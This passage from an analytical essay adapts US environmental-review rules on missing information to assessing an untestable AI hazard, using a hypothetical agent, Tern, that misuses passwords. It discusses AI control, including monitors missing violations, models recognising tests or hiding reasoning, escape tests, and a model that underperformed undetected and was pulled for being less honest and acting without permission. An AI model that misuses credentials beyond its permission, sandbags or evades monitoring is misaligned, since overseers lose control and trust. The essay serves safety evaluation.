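General release needs a separate decision, and the same evidence cannot support a short finding for it. At a million tasks a year, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 violations instead of ten. Customers would use real data, and nobody could check each log before the next task began. The company must either carry out a full assessment or remove Tern's access to passwords and show that the restriction works.

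A successful trial would not change this. Another 500 clean tasks would bring the total to 800 and lower the upper bound to about 0.4%, which still allows for more than 3,000 violations a year.

### Signs of a bad finding

Some faults are visible without any technical knowledge of the model:

- A bare conclusion. The finding calls the risk low but gives no fact that, if it turned out to be false, would change the answer.
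- Precise figures with little behind them. The summary gives a rate to several decimal places, as at Longhorn, and the doubts appear only in an appendix.
- One release split into small steps. Suppose 100 teams each get their own 500-task trial of Tern. Each trial might cause ten violations at a 2% rate, but together they might cause 1,000. CEQ's template treats federal actions as connected if one automatically triggers another, cannot proceed without it, or depends on the same larger plan for its justification. A reviewer can ask the same about a series of trials, and should count them all against one annual limit.
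- Safeguards that nobody checks. The finding promises monitoring but doesn't say who will do it, what result would count as failure or what the company would do next.
- No expiry date. The company can go on citing the finding after the model, its tools and its users have all changed.

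## Conducting a full assessment without a direct test

Suppose Tern's company begins a full assessment because it can't support a short finding for general release. Its engineers object that the study is pointless. The short review ended in "unknown" because nobody had a practical way to measure how often Tern misuses passwords. The engineers argue that a longer review would use the same tests and reach the same result several months later.

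The assessment can identify which part of the hazard is unknown, measure the other parts, and compare versions of Tern that depend less on the unknown part, even if the engineers are right that it won't measure the rate directly. American agencies had to do similar work for decades under a rule on missing information.

### The worst-case rule of 1978

CEQ wrote the first version of the rule in 1978, and the Federal Register (1986) reprints it. An agency that found a gap in its knowledge while writing a full statement had to disclose the gap. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. Otherwise, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was.

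The Galveston Bay tanker case shows the purpose of the worst-case analysis rule. Rosenbaum (1984) explained in *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* that the Army Corps of Engineers' models could follow spilled oil for only 24 hours. The worst-case analysis had to cover what might happen after that.

Two later cases concerned herbicides that the Bureau of Land Management sprayed on forests in Oregon. The Bureau argued that serious harm to people's health was too unlikely to analyse. According to Aagaard's *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (2012), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and suggested that even a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe would require an analysis.

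The Bureau had also assumed that some level of exposure to the herbicides was safe. The studies conflicted, and Rosenbaum thought a court would normally leave such an assumption to the agency's experts. But in a worst-case analysis, the agency had to make the most pessimistic assumption the evidence could reasonably support, which was that no level was safe. An AI reviewer can use the same method to check any safety argument that contains an untested assumption.

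### The four statements required from 1986

When it proposed changing the worst-case requirement, CEQ (1985) worried that courts were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", under which an agency need not study remote and highly speculative effects. The proposal drew 184 comments, 81 of them from business and industry, and most favoured a change. CEQ dropped the requirement in 1986 because it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

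Agencies still had to disclose gaps and obtain essential information at any cost short of exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to obtain the information, the full statement now had to include four things:

1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
2. an explanation of its relevance to the significant harms that the agency could reasonably foresee;
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
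4. the agency's own evaluation of the harms, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

The fourth item answers the engineers' objection, because it meant an agency couldn't stop after admitting its ignorance. The agency's summary of the evidence also had to include opposing views with scientific support.

The rule covered low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and the analysis did not rest on pure conjecture. CEQ explained that missing information triggered these duties. The credibility standard applied to the evidence an agency then used, so an agency could not avoid the analysis by arguing that the evidence was thin. Agencies no longer had to state a probability, though CEQ encouraged them to do so when the figure was relatively reliable. This is sensible for an untestable hazard, because an agency required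 to state a probability would often have to invent one.

CEQ also removed a mid-study requirement to weigh the need for the project against its risks. It thought officials should do this at the end, when they had the whole statement.

The Ninth Circuit kept ordering worst-case analyses anyway. Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, described two such orders then before the Supreme Court, one concerning the Elk Creek dam and the other a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. In the ski resort case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the 1986 rule, so agencies did not have to analyse the worst case. The Court added that an agency that has properly identified and evaluated the environmental harm may still decide that other values outweigh it.

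The 1986 wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), but CEQ has since removed it along with its other regulations, so it now binds only agencies that have kept similar wording. An AI regulator or developer could adopt the four items almost unchanged.

### For and against describing the worst case

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 both involved risks that people had dismissed as improbable. Afterward, several legal scholars asked CEQ to restore the worst-case rule. They argued that officials who have to describe a disaster are more likely to require extra safety measures, and can also plan a response or reconsider the project.

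Aagaard opposed this for three reasons. The worst case is often unclear, because some disasters are too unlikely to be worth studying. Environmental planning involves so many uncertainties that agencies could not analyse a worst case for each one. Agencies also tend to play down unlikely dangers while their opponents focus on them, so the two sides would argue about which disaster to describe. He would instead make agencies explain how each important uncertainty affects their decision.

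His approach is better for AI. The worst case for almost any advanced model is a global catastrophe, and describing it wouldn't help anyone choose between two versions. A range of bad outcomes is more useful. Tern might open a colleague's calendar with a stolen password, send payroll records to a stranger or delete a customer's backups. The assessors can ask which of these each version could still do. Rosenbaum thought a worst-case analysis was unnecessary if it could not reasonably change the decision, and that is a good test for when to stop.

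The analysis also has to come while the project can still be stopped. The Ninth Circuit once let the government sell offshore oil leases without first analysing the worst possible spill, because the government could still refuse to let companies develop the leases. An AI company's last comparable chance to stop comes just before it publishes a model's weights.

### Abilities the hazard depends on

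Assessors can begin by testing whether the model has the skills that the harm requires. Failure after serious elicitation can exclude a hazard, as it did for break-ins by Tern, but passing is only weak evidence that the model can cause the harm. Although Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI ran harder tests on well-protected software before classifying the model as Critical. This method can't exclude the password hazard, because Tern already has the skills that hazard requires.

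### Models of the path from system to harm

A path model divides the harm into steps and estimates each one separately. For Tern, the expected number of serious violations a year is:

N × t × u × m × s

The table gives invented values for each quantity.

| Quantity | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N: tasks a year | 1,000,000 | The company's sales forecast |
| t: share of tasks in which the permitted route is blocked and a password is within reach | 5% | Logs from the 500-task trial, where this happened 25 times |
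| u: share of those tasks in which Tern uses the password | Unknown | Tests that recreate the temptation |
| m: share of uses that the monitor fails to stop | 10% at most | 30 staged violations, all of which the monitor stopped |
| s: share of unstopped uses that do serious harm | 20% | Expert estimates, based on what customers' passwords protect |

Multiplying the known values gives 1,000 × u serious violations a year. The company can tolerate ten, so u must be no more than 1%. By the rule of three, 300 different tempting tasks without a violation would support that figure. Without the path model, the company would need 300,000 clean runs.

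This improvement comes from studying the rest of the system. The assessors now know how low Tern's rate of misuse has to be and where to look for misuse, though they still don't know the true rate.

Path models give inaccurate estimates when the steps affect one another. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used, multiplying the success probabilities of the stages gave Claude Mythos Preview about one-seventh of the chance of success it showed in testing. An AI model that gets through one difficult stage may be more likely to get through the next.

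The assessors may also miss a path to harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Someone outside the development team should therefore look for missing paths before anyone estimates probabilities.

### Expert estimates

The assessors will have no data for some steps, such as estimating the share of Tern's unstopped violations that would do serious harm. They can ask experts instead, preferably about one step at a time. Each expert first privately gives low, central and high estimates, with reasons. The experts then read one another's reasons and may revise their estimates. The assessors should publish the whole range, because an average can hide a serious disagreement. They can also ask the experts a few questions whose answers they already know, to see who is overconfident.

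Anthropic's biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 relied partly on this kind of judgement, because graders scored each team's report for feasibility. This is a weakness because nobody can safely carry out a dangerous plan to find out whether the graders were right. Experts on biological weapons rarely get the chance to learn from their mistakes, as weather forecasters do when they check a forecast the next day.

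### Contained trials

A small trial can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

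A trial in an artificial setting can be much larger than one on real work, as with Anthropic's 1,800 sandbox scenarios for Mythos 5.2, but the model may identify the setting as a test. This is less likely during real work, but people are then exposed to the model's failures.

Assessors can test the barriers that contain a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests show whether the barriers hold against those models, but not whether a model would try to escape without being told to, or whether the barriers would hold against a more capable successor.

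### Evidence from incidents

A single incident proves that a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Investigators can learn more by recreating it. In its training guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to look for the root cause with two kinds of experiment, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. In resampling, they restart the model from a point before the failure and see what it does over repeated attempts. In ablation, they remove one possible cause and see whether the failure disappears.

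Suppose Tern uses a password without permission during its trial. The assessors restart it 200 times from just before that moment, and it uses the password in 60 of those runs. Tern therefore does this about 30% of the time in that situation, so the original failure was not a fluke. If the assessors delete a line in the instructions that says the task is urgent and the rate falls to 2%, they have also found much of the cause.

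The main weakness of incident evidence is that it covers only the incidents somebody notices. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, for example, missed one of the four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Such evidence also tends to arrive after the harm has occurred.

### Safety cases

The assessors now have several kinds of incomplete evidence and need to show how they fit together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The person writing a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "Tern will commit fewer than ten serious violations a year in ordinary office use", then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

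OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 for safety cases about frontier training. Each case must cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set the levels of recognition that would block a training run, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

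The guidelines also require a dissent report, in which another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The people responsible for the training run must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

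These are good rules, and the dissent report is worth copying in any full assessment, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passes still needs one case for internal use and another for release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

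### Where untested assumptions enter

Apollo Research, one of the four outside organisations working inside OpenAI, is examining an argument of this type. Its team of six has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
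- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model made ten attempts. If monitors had a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten would be one in 10 billion, so a clean record would be excellent evidence. If they had only a 10% chance of catching each one, they would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

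OpenAI has some reason to doubt that it can detect deliberate underperformance, because Astra underperformed without being caught when researchers told it to. Such a test shows what a model can hide when instructed, but nobody has a direct test of what it would hide for its own reasons.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 relied on both the models' lack of strong hidden abilities and monitoring. These two protections could fail together, because a hidden ability might be a talent for evading monitors. To use invented figures, if the first protection had a 5% chance of failing and the second 10%, both would fail 0.5% of the time if the failures were unrelated, but 5% of the time if the second failed whenever the first did. Any argument that counts several layers of protection therefore has to explain why they would not fail together.

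Tern's path model also counts only tasks in which the permitted route is blocked, so it implicitly assumes that Tern never misuses a password when the permitted route works. If Tern did so in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, that would add 19 serious violations a year, almost twice what the company can tolerate.

The court's approach to the herbicides suggests that the assessors should list every untested assumption, replace each with the worst one the evidence reasonably supports, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Tern's would not, because the original 300 clean runs are compatible with misuse in 1% of ordinary tasks. The company could instead drop the assumption and test a representative sample of all tasks, which would require 6,000 clean runs. That is 20 times the number calculated from the path model, but only a fiftieth of 300,000.

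That figure still depends on the monitor's performance on staged violations. If the monitor would miss half of Tern's real violations instead of a tenth, the company would need 30,000 clean runs. If Tern recognises tests, no number of runs will be enough by itself.

### Proceed, limit, test or wait

A full assessment can lead to four decisions, and each leaves somebody exposed to what nobody knows.

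The developer can proceed if the expected harm is tolerable even under the worst reasonable assumptions. Customers and strangers then bear the physical risk, though most of them had no say in the decision. The developer should therefore pay for any damage, keep looking for incidents, and publish what it finds. Other people have little reason to trust an estimate if the developer won't accept responsibility for it.

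A developer can proceed within limits if some uses are safe enough and others remain doubtful. OpenAI did this when it restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Users who understand what is unknown can reasonably accept some of the risk to themselves. They can't accept it on behalf of other people, such as customers whose records they hold, so the limits should protect those people first. The developer bears the cost of the limits, including lost sales.

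If a particular test could change the decision, the developer can pay for it before going further. The developer should bear the cost and the delay because it will profit from a good result. If a test would help the whole industry, several companies or a government could reasonably share the cost. Safety work should also come first when resources are short. For example, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August 2026 until it could move the work to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

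The last choice is to wait. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. The company's head of safety systems gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the work was not wasted. Waiting costs the developer money and deprives other people of the system's benefits. A decision to wait should specify what evidence would end the wait and when the decision will be reviewed.

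A company that waits alone may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards to reduce this disadvantage, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set capability threshold, which rightly makes the developer responsible for resolving the doubt. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. OpenAI also wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

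Tern's company can choose different outcomes for different versions. It could sell a version without access to passwords as soon as it has shown that the restriction works, and pay for the 6,000 tasks before offering the full version. If Tern seems to recognise those tasks as tests, the company should delay the full version.
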